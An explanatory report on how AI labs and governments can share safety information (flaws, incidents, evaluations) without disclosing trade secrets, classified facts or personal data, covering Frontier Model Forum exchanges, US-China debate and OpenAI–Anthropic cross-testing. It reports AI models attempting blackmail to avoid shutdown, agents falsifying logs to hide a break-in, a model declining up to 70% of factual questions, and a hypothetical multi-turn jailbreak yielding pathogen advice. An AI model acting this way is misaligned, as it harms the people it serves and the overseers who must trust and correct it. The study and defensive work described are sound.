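# Cooperating on AI safety without disclosing security secrets, trade secrets or personal data

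## What would the partners share, and what must they keep secret?

Safety information is knowledge that helps prevent harm from AI systems: flaws in models, incidents, threats, test methods and results, safeguards, and estimates of risk. Companies and governments have good reason to pool it. Competing models resemble one another, so a weakness in one may well exist in the others, and an accident with a single system can do damage in several countries. But the documents that contain safety information usually also contain commercial methods, personal data and sometimes state secrets. Much of the difficulty of cooperating is in sharing the safety information without disclosing the rest.

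Suppose a frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, learns that a user has stumbled on a way past the safeguards that stop its model from helping with a dangerous pathogen. A series of innocent-looking requests ends with the model giving laboratory advice it should refuse to give. The lab's engineers reproduce the attack and start on a repair. Rival labs need to know soon, because they have similar models behind similar safeguards. The engineers' full report would help them a lot, but it would also reveal the exact wording of the attack, the safeguard's design and why it failed, the user's conversation (including anything the user mentioned about an employer or an illness), and the model's answers, which may include biological facts that a government classifies.

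The case is invented, but labs and governments already do similar work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming, in which company and government testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse to find weak points before anyone could exploit them.

### Who takes part

Frontier labs hold most of the safety information because they own the models and the records of how people use them. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. They include the UK AI Security Institute and a US centre, housed in the standards agency NIST, that changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026. The US centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Independent evaluators are outside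 organisations that examine a lab's models and safety practices, though labs can limit their access or do without them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum is the non-profit through which the largest Western frontier labs exchange safety and security information. Rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, are included because each fears both the other's accidents and its progress. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

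These parties can work together more or less closely, and scholars disagree on the terms for this. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "coordination" when several parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, "collaboration" when they pursue a shared goal jointly, and "cooperation" for both. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a common intent for AI, was coordination, while a joint testing exercise by the US and UK institutes was collaboration.

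The labs in the pathogen case can coordinate without revealing any of the original attack if each promises to test its own safeguards against long runs of innocent requests. But if they build the test together, at least one of them has to share the attack with the others.

### Kinds of safety information

A flaw is a weakness in a model, or in the system around it, that an attacker can exploit, such as the way past the pathogen safeguard. OpenAI's post describes a real case from another domain, in which the US centre found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain circumstances, they could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

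Incidents are events in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Near misses may be more useful to share than the famous cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* covers a proposed exchange for confidential reports of incidents, including near misses. In that article, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that an agent which probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other organisations running similar systems need to know about that pattern. He adds that the usual channels for reporting software flaws don't suit such behaviour well, because there is no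 patch to issue.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two ways of passing on incident information. Information sharing is ongoing, mostly voluntary and runs in several directions, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. The Forum warns that companies will say less if a confidential remark to other members can trigger a duty to report. The incentive it describes is real, although the Forum is an industry body and has an interest in light reporting duties.

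Threat information covers who is attacking and how. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have exchanged signs of adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers, against the owner's terms. The labs fear copies without safety limits, but they also fear cheap competitors, so it is unclear how much of this exchange is about safety.

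It is harder to decide whether to share test methods and results. A test of whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens needs a set of tasks, a way of scoring the answers, and elicitation, the techniques for drawing out the most a model can do. A government institute can use all of this to repeat the test on other models, but a malicious reader can use the elicitation techniques to get the dangerous answers. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, raises this danger about detailed evaluation methods and also warns that results can point a competitor or an attacker to a line of work they would not have thought promising.

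Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that catches misuse, and protection of the model weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Bucknall and colleagues say that each developer must keep its own security measures confidential, but that common standards for securing weights are possible. Even risk estimates, such as a forecast that next year's models will be able to guide a novice through a given laboratory step, can be harmful to share. Thurnherr notes that a credible estimate of a specific misuse may give a malicious actor a reason to seek unauthorised access to the model.

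### Classified information, trade secrets and personal data

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to cleared people because its release would harm national security. In AI safety, this information often has little to do with AI itself. Bucknall and colleagues say that testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involves sensitive national-security information. They add that estimating what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The government controls the information, but the people hit by a weapon or an attack would bear the harm, wherever they live. A state can repair a weak point in its networks, though slowly and at great cost, but nobody can take back a method for making a pathogen more dangerous once it has been released.

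A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In the pathogen case, the safeguard's design and the training methods that a careless report would reveal are both trade secrets of the lab. Disclosure hurts the lab first. A court may award it money, and engineers can replace a compromised filter, but a competitor that has understood a training method will still know it. Disclosure can also harm others. Thurnherr observes that a rival state that obtains model weights may catch up with the leading companies more quickly. Labs may also stop confiding in an institute that leaks company secrets, at least where no law compels them to share information.

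Personal data is information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified from it. The lab stores the user's conversation, but disclosing it could seriously harm the user. For example, a graduate student who asked clumsy questions about a virus might come under suspicion of planning an attack. Deleting the student's name may not be enough to hide their identity if the text mentions a small laboratory and a rare organism. A person can change a leaked password but can't as easily repair a reputation or make a medical history private again.

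The lab therefore has all three kinds of secret in one file and the right to disclose only its own trade secret. It can do so if it thinks the danger is great enough, but it cannot waive the user's privacy or the government's classification, even with good motives.

The attack itself fits none of the three definitions well. A user found it by chance, it need not mention any person, and the lab does not profit from it. The reason to keep it secret is that it works. The partners could protect every legally recognised secret and still publish the attack, which is the most dangerous information in the file.

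### What, to whom, and with what assurance

Any arrangement for sharing safety information has to settle what the holder shares, who receives it, and what assurance the holder gets about how the recipient will use it.

Partners can share anything from a whole file to a single sentence, and whether sharing is safe often depends on the level of detail. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising weapons information. An AI lab may or may not be able to describe a safeguard against pathogen misuse without revealing its secrets.

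Each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak, as Thurnherr notes, but it also matters who the recipients are. A rival lab can repair its own model, an institute can check the models of several labs, and a health ministry can do neither but may need to know that the danger exists. A page that is useful to some of them only adds risk when shared with others.

Assurance is the hardest of the three to supply, because a recipient cannot unlearn what it has read. Promises, contracts with penalties, legal duties and technical barriers that prevent copying can all provide some assurance. For instance, the Forum's 2025 agreement lets members share only information about a few categories of risk, and use it only for listed safety and security purposes. Contracts provide little assurance between rival governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA he expects the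 durability of the US-China incident channel to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

A holder that wants to send more detail has to choose fewer recipients or demand stronger assurance. If it wants to warn the whole world, it has to accept having no assurance at all.

### Three ways to disclose the pathogen flaw

The lab in the opening case could publish everything. It could use a restricted exchange, in which named members share specified information and agree to limits on how they use it and pass it on. Or it could disclose only the result: the safeguard failed, the failure was serious, and a repair is in place.

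| Part of the lab's file | Full publication | Restricted exchange | Result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Anyone can try it | Members' safety staff try it on their own models | Stays with the lab |
| The safeguard | Competitors and attackers can study the design | Members learn why it failed, without the full design | Stays with the lab |
| The user's conversation | Exposes the user | Members get a rewritten example | Stays with the lab |
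| The biological facts | May break the law and help a malicious reader | The lab leaves them out | Stay with the lab |
| What a rival lab can do | Repair its model, in a race with attackers | Repair its model before attackers learn of the flaw | Look for the flaw without directions |

Publication reaches labs outside any sharing group and lets independent researchers check the claim. The harm it can do depends heavily on whether developers can still fix the affected models. A lab that serves its model from its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. But many developers, including most Chinese ones, release open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, and the developers cannot fix those copies. A published attack that transfers to such a model stays useful for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

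Sharing only a result reveals very little, which protects the lab's secrets but limits how useful the notice is to the recipient. The Forum has drafted a common scale that could make such notices more informative. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, the draft grades a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability the attacker gains over existing tools, how widely the technique applies, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, which the lab could send to rivals and governments without describing the attack. The scale so far covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on the draft while it takes comments until 21 December 2026. Even with a finished scale, the recipient could not check the score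 and would have to search its own model for the vulnerability.

The restricted exchange is the best of the three in this case for rivals with similar models, because they need the attack itself, have the staff to act on it, and are few enough to hold to an agreement. According to its *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum's own exchange covers biological threats, so the case would fall within its scope. Labs outside the membership would still need a warning, but a bare result, sent after the members have made their repairs, is probably the most they could safely get.

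The lab would still have to show the biological passages to the government and ask which of the model's answers it would classify, because engineers without security clearance, at that lab or the others, may be unable to tell.

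## Which safety knowledge can be shared without helping a rival?

A safety report can help a competitor even after a lab removes every name, trade secret and classified fact from it, because methods that make a model safer often make it more capable too. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality. It gives companies and governments a reason to keep safety methods secret even where no law requires it.

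### How safety work makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that also makes a model more useful. A developer shows people pairs of answers from a model and asks which is better. The developer uses their choices to train a scoring model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjusts the original model over many rounds until its answers earn high scores. Depending on which answers people prefer, the model can learn to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or to write code that runs, which makes it a better product. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, points out that a developer can use the same method to train a model towards freedom and equality or towards Chinese Communist Party ideology.

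RAND also describes less direct ways that sharing safety work can help a rival. A developer can use a test of whether a model helps with offensive cyber operations to train a model in that skill. Safety research can also produce insights that later speed up other work. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network, aims to provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In a few cases, its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made the systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency helps developers with little computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

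Elicitation creates a similar problem, because an evaluator has to get a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the instruction is valuable in evaluations, and developers have also built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. An evaluator who shares a new technique like this may be giving away a product improvement. Anyone trying to build a dangerous ability can also use the score from a numerical test of it to measure their progress.

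Thurnherr warns that even bare results can help a rival decide what to research. Suppose an institute reports that a model became much better at planning laboratory work once its developer connected it to a certain kind of search tool. Even if the report contains no code or data, a rival that doubted such tools now knows they are worth the effort.

To measure how far safety and capability overlap, *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on standard safety tests with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, so a developer could improve them just by building a bigger model. The label "safety" is therefore a poor guide to what is harmless to share, although the study doesn't prove that a method invented to raise a safety score would strengthen a rival's model. Labs may have noticed this too. *On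 closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, lists the fear of helping competitors among the reasons labs might withhold safety work.

RAND raises another concern, which would apply even if safety and capability techniques did not overlap. Better safety techniques ("seatbelts and brakes") may lead a country to take more risks. American policymakers decided against giving Pakistan permissive action links, devices designed to prevent unauthorised detonation, which the Soviet Union had received. They feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a military might put a slightly safer but still unreliable model into a weapons system and start a crisis.

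### Four risks in four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of joint technical work between rival states carry these dangers, and how badly. They consider four risks:

- Cooperation could advance the global frontier, meaning that the most capable systems anywhere become more capable.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as knowledge of weapons or of a country's digital infrastructure.
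- It could create openings for harm, for example by letting a partner hide a backdoor in a system that both sides build.

Sharing a new technique that speeds up the leader and the follower equally would advance the frontier without changing the gap between them. If the leader already uses the technique and the follower lacks it, sharing it would narrow the gap without advancing the frontier. A government that cares mainly about its lead will worry more about helping the follower catch up, while one that fears powerful AI in anyone's hands will worry more about advancing the frontier.

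The paper applies the four risks to four areas of work. Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that researchers use for safety work, from testing programs to computer clusters. Evaluations are methods for measuring a model's abilities and safety. Bucknall and colleagues rate the combinations as follows:

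| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival relative to oneself | Exposes other sensitive information | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

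They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals. Verification is easier because the person checking a claim needs to learn only whether it is true. For example, confirming that a model was trained on one particular dataset is verification, while finding out which data it was trained on is an evaluation and may turn up anything. Partners can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty applies the same principle. It lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance.

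The risks of verification come mostly from building and using verification tools. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a check into it, and an inspector who counts processors in a data centre may also see how its owner protects the building. A partner could also plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders who find faults.

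Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because the partners write down what all of them already know, and nobody needs access to a model. Political problems are more likely. States and companies have often used standard-setting to promote their own interests, although the paper treats misuse by Chinese participants as an exception. A protocol that contains only common knowledge also won't teach a less advanced developer a safeguard it lacks, but it can still help by making everyone use the safeguards they know about.

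Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful system, and a shared facility that builds on national ones may reveal their details. But partners who share a machine have a better chance of noticing what the others do with it. Sharing evaluations risks exposing sensitive information because tests for weapons-related abilities rely on specialist knowledge of weapons. Joint testing may also require giving a rival access to the model.

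Differences within an area can matter more than differences between areas. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software, such as the UK institute's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, probably reveals nothing sensitive, even though it counts as infrastructure. Rivals could also work together on tests for false or biased answers without covering weapons. The ranking is also close, since evaluations are rated half a step worse than verification on three of the risks and the same on opportunities for harm.

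These ratings are all expert judgement. The paper's 22 authors reasoned from examples and earlier research. They didn't measure what any rival had gained from a joint project or define how large a "moderate" risk is. They say that their list of risks may be incomplete, that they didn't study the benefits of cooperation in each area, and that governments shouldn't avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations just because it is harder.

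### Sorting single pieces of information

Thurnherr, who is one of the 22, has also proposed a procedure for deciding about one kind of information at a time. She wrote it for the UK and US institutes, to help them choose what to share with an international network of AI safety institutes. The procedure begins by asking whether sharing would do any good, by building trust, capacity or consensus. If it would, the institute asks two more questions:

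1. Does the information include anything sensitive or proprietary?
2. Could it advance capability research or increase national security risks if it leaked?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. If either answer is yes, it keeps the information from the network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. This produces three tiers:

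| Tier | What the institute does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Shares by default | Incident definitions, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, lessons from running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Decides case by case | Unfinished safety research, risk estimates, detailed evaluation methods, test results after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Withholds from the network, may share with an ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyberattacks on labs |

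A definition of an AI incident is an easy case. It has to specify which events count, how much damage there must be, and what it means for an AI system to cause something. Sharing it has a clear benefit, because agreement on these points would make an international reporting system easier to set up. It is a "No Brainer" because it contains no company's secrets and a leak would not help anyone build a better model. The institute should still be careful about the examples it uses to explain the definition. Detailed accounts of real break-ins at frontier labs would be "High Trust" information, because they could help someone steal a model.

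A detailed method for testing biological knowledge is a harder case. Sharing it would let other institutes run the test themselves. Whether it contains anything sensitive or proprietary depends on who wrote the tasks. But it seems a leak could cause harm, because the method describes how to draw dangerous answers out of a model. On a strict reading, the institute should therefore withhold it. Thurnherr nevertheless places detailed evaluation methods in the "Gray Area", perhaps because they also include tests of harmless abilities. She recommends dividing her categories more finely in future, which would help with the biological test. The institute could share the testing software, the scoring rule and the number of attempts the model gets, while keeping the tasks and the elicitation techniques to itself or giving them to a single ally.

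The third case is test results from before a model's release. Other governments would want them so they could prepare for what the model can do. But the results describe an unreleased product, and a leak could help commercial competitors or a rival state. Because sharing them would be both useful and risky, Thurnherr classifies them as "High Trust" information. After the release, Thurnherr moves the same results into the "Gray Area" because competitors can then test the model themselves, although publishing every detail might still annoy the developer.

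Unfortunately, a warning is most useful before the release. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends that the United States and China update each other on their internal AI capabilities, so that each can judge whether the other is getting close to catastrophically dangerous systems. Thurnherr's procedure would keep most such updates secret. She prioritizes protecting the labs' trust and the technological lead of the two countries her procedure covers, whereas *The Closing Window* focuses on what rivals would need to know before they agreed to stop.

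Her question about leaks also needs a stricter reading when the recipient is a rival. Information shared within a network of institutes may never leak, but a government that sends information directly to a rival has to assume the rival will use it.

### Should the United States do technical safety work with China?

RAND's commentary recommends engagement with China, but preferably not on technical matters. It bases this recommendation partly on the history of permissive action links. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before the United States shared the technology, whereas a lack of earlier contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. If a large AI accident ever requires joint action, existing relationships between experts will help.

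In a commentary, RAND suggests that the United States and China discuss risk-management frameworks, incident reporting, the experience of running a safety institute, and "red lines", the points at which a model's dangerous behaviour or abilities deserve greater concern. The United States might learn more than it shares on some of these topics. When RAND published the commentary, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

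The case against technical work with China is that it could strengthen a competitor and give it capabilities to use against the United States and its allies. A historical study by Jeffrey Ding offers some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the study as finding that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Many AI safeguards are more complex than the early permissive action links (locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons), especially if they depend on how a lab trained its model.

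The usual reply is that China's researchers are highly skilled and will eventually discover most of the same things, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts much of this but answers that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster. Sebastian Mallaby denies that there is much of a lead. According to *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), a summary of his *New York Times* opinion piece, he returned from a reporting trip to four Chinese cities convinced that the United States and China were tied in the AI race, and he argues that Washington should work with Beijing on safety if it cannot stop China's progress.

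*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes a more optimistic view of what competitors can share. More than 100 people from 11 countries gave feedback on the document around a conference in April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who spoke for themselves, not their employers. Max Tegmark, one of the organisers, told Euronews (2025) that the companies had sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns.

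The document's main idea is the "area of mutual interest", which covers research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. Its examples include carefully defined risk thresholds (levels of danger at which a developer has to act), verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

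The aviation comparison fits some of these well and others badly. If Boeing tells Airbus about a part that cracks, Airbus can build a safer aircraft but not a faster one. A lab that explains a training method may help its competitor build a model that is both safer and more capable. Sharing a threshold is more like reporting the cracked part, since knowing at what point to stop doesn't tell a developer how to reach that point. But to apply a threshold, a developer needs a test that shows when its model has reached it. For biological weapons, that test is the kind of method that Thurnherr hesitates to share and that Bucknall and colleagues rate as moderately likely to expose sensitive information.

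The updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), is a little more cautious. It describes areas of mutual interest as those where collaboration has minimal downside risks, and it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. By making that exception, Bengio and colleagues concede much of RAND's point, although they still urge countries and companies to agree on sharing information and doing research together.

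The 2025 and 2026 documents both cite work by Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped produce all three texts. The two documents are therefore not independent support for that work, but they do show that people from rival companies and countries were willing to discuss the idea and put their names to it.

Several American authors went further than RAND in 2026. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes that the two governments start by exchanging information about AI risks and ways to assess and mitigate them, without expecting to reach an agreement. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes sharing AI research, among other measures. MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution article *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce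 Urgent AI Risks* (2026), as summarised by UDLAP Observatorio Global under the same title, recommends working together on technical issues as more realistic than trying to settle wider political disputes.

The Brookings article's advice sounds like the opposite of RAND's, partly because the two use "technical" differently. The article contrasts technical issues with politics, while RAND contrasts them with governance. A joint list of dangerous abilities that developers should test for could fit both sets of advice.

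Others propose that the two countries act separately on the same knowledge. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes his version, "AI safety in parallel", as modest and pragmatic. In *MAD problem*, a magazine report, Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that if both sides read the same technical papers, both may respond reasonably. The report also suggests that the two countries could agree on how to test models without sharing their findings. This would protect most secrets, but neither government would know what the other had found or whether it had run the tests properly.

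### The premises behind the disagreement

Whether a technical method is worth sharing depends on how valuable a lead of a few months is, how much time the method would save the rival, and how much of the harm from an unsafe rival system would reach the country that shares it. It also depends on whether safer systems would tempt the rival to take bigger risks.

Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the capability. This estimate is relevant to China's position because most Chinese developers release open-weight models, but it doesn't directly compare the United States and China. It fits RAND's assumption of a lead of months better than Mallaby's description of a dead heat. If progress at the leading labs becomes much faster, the case RAND singles out, a lead of a few months could mean a large gap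 in ability. Otherwise, it may bring little more than a year of good sales.

The claim that China would discover the same methods anyway is harder to test. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a count by the research group Concordia AI reported in Jewish World Review. RAND wrote in January 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety, though its lead may be less clear now. But a count of papers doesn't show whether Chinese researchers have found the methods that American labs keep secret. None of the 2026 works discussed here measures how much time a rival would save by receiving a particular safety method. Researchers could measure part of the effect by giving published safety methods to a second team and testing how much its models improved at unrelated tasks.

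The argument that a rival would discover a safeguard anyway is also a weaker reason to share it than it seems, because if discovery is certain and quick, neither sharing nor secrecy achieves much. Suppose an American lab has a safeguard that a Chinese lab would invent on its own in four months. By sharing it today, the American lab would give up at most four months of advantage on that technique, and the Chinese lab would have the safeguard only four months sooner.

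Sharing a safety method is least likely to help a rival compete when the method has little commercial value. Companies have strong reasons to look for techniques that make their models more useful, so they will probably discover those without help. They have less reason to look for a method that only prevents misuse, so a rival that receives one gains safety it might not have reached for years. Bengio and colleagues list some candidates among their research priorities, including shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data, and ways of making a model forget dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that users can't easily train it back in. Neither should make a model better at ordinary work. Sharing a filter still carries some risk, because a very detailed one could serve as a guide to the material it removes.

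The benefit of sharing is greatest when harm crosses borders. An attacker in a third country, for example, could use a poorly safeguarded Chinese model against an American hospital, whether China or the United States was ahead in AI. The 2026 Consensus reports a broad expectation among scientists that cyberattack abilities on the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview will spread, partly through open models with ineffective safeguards, and disrupt cybersecurity within months. If they are right, the months of lead that RAND wants to protect are also the time that other developers have left to improve their safeguards.

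RAND's concern about seatbelts and brakes remains untested. The Pakistani case can't settle it, because the United States withheld the devices and never saw how Pakistan would have behaved with them. The concern also applies to some nontechnical help, which RAND accepts could have the same effect as technical work.

A good deal of safety may not require sharing knowledge that could help a rival. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and lacked incentives and accountability more than knowledge. Rivals can urge each other to adopt methods that are already public without giving up any lead.

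## How do competing labs exchange safety information, and does competition law allow it?

Six companies already share with their rivals some of the safety information that the labs in the pathogen case would need, under an agreement they signed in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers warnings more than methods, which makes it less likely that a shared safety technique will strengthen a competitor. But American law limits what competitors may tell each other and forbids most agreements between them to produce less. Companies and officials have argued over whether AI safety needs an exception to these rules since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

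### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six companies are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope and setting up legal protections. An item has to belong to one of three categories:

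- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws. Examples are jailbreaks, inputs crafted to make a model fail, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting without human control.

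This list does not include prices, customers or release dates. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves out more general problems of AI, for which it thinks other channels exist. It argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that build the defences and means they receive far fewer irrelevant notices.

The agreement permits uses such as improving safeguards, safety testing, monitoring, incident planning, safety research and some training. A lab may generate artificial examples of an attack and train its model to resist them, but only to close a known safety gap. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the lab has kept to that limit.

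The Forum has only partly described how information passes from one company to another. In early trials, it arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. It has since built a confidential exchange system. The lab would probably share the pathogen jailbreak through this system as a vulnerability, and the published rules would not require it to include the user's conversation or the design of its safeguard.

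The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have used the system to exchange security vulnerabilities, whole collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The protocols suggest that the companies share some defensive methods as well as warnings. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. A question about how a virus spreads between cells might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning harm, and each lab has to decide how its model should answer.

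The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know how soon a member is expected to pass on a warning, whether a member that contributes nothing still receives everything, or what happens to a member that misuses shared information. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples and doesn't say how many items have been shared.

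Membership also limits the exchange. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, points out that neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startup belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try the exchange with other frontier companies and to look for suitable ways to share information with governments.

### The exchange on distillation

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to counter adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation requires a large number of requests, but each lab sees only the requests sent to its own service, so someone who spreads them across three services may attract less attention at each. If the labs compare what they see, they have a better chance of noticing the pattern, identifying who is behind it and blocking the accounts.

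The labs do this partly because they fear copies without safeguards and partly because they fear cheap competitors. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the labs billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an anonymous source cited by Hindustan Times. The labs have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

Both reasons can be sincere, but they affect customers differently. Labs that work together to stop a cheap imitation may deprive customers of a cheap product, whereas warning each other about a pathogen jailbreak helps block only a dangerous use. Antitrust officials therefore have more reason to look closely at the distillation exchange. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined in April to comment directly on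 that exchange but said that his staff monitored information sharing among AI companies.

Evidence of distillation is also more sensitive than details of a jailbreak. A lab can describe a jailbreak without naming anyone, but to warn a rival about someone who is copying models, it may have to disclose which accounts sent the requests, who paid for them and how much they used the service. Competitors normally keep such customer information from each other. People familiar with the exchange told the newspaper that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Just Security treats the case as evidence that fear of antitrust law deters useful cooperation. That may be right, but the companies would also benefit commercially from the legal clarity they are asking for.

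### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The testers used an API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards, because filters that block dangerous requests would have interrupted the tests.

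OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, which avoided many false statements but made the models less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

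Anthropic placed the models in simulated situations and looked for harmful behaviour. It judged that o3 behaved about as well as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more readily helped simulated users with dangerous projects, including synthesising drugs and planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to shut them down.

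Neither company saw the other's model weights, training data or training methods. Each also ran its own tests, so it did not have to give its rival a finished set of tasks and scoring rules, although the model owner's computers necessarily processed every prompt. This arrangement solves part of the problem with sharing evaluations. The results were less useful as warnings because the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

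The two companies kept competing during the exercise. *Wired* reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two uses are hard to separate in practice, because a company that studies a rival's model for safety will also learn where the model is strong.

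### What competition law forbids

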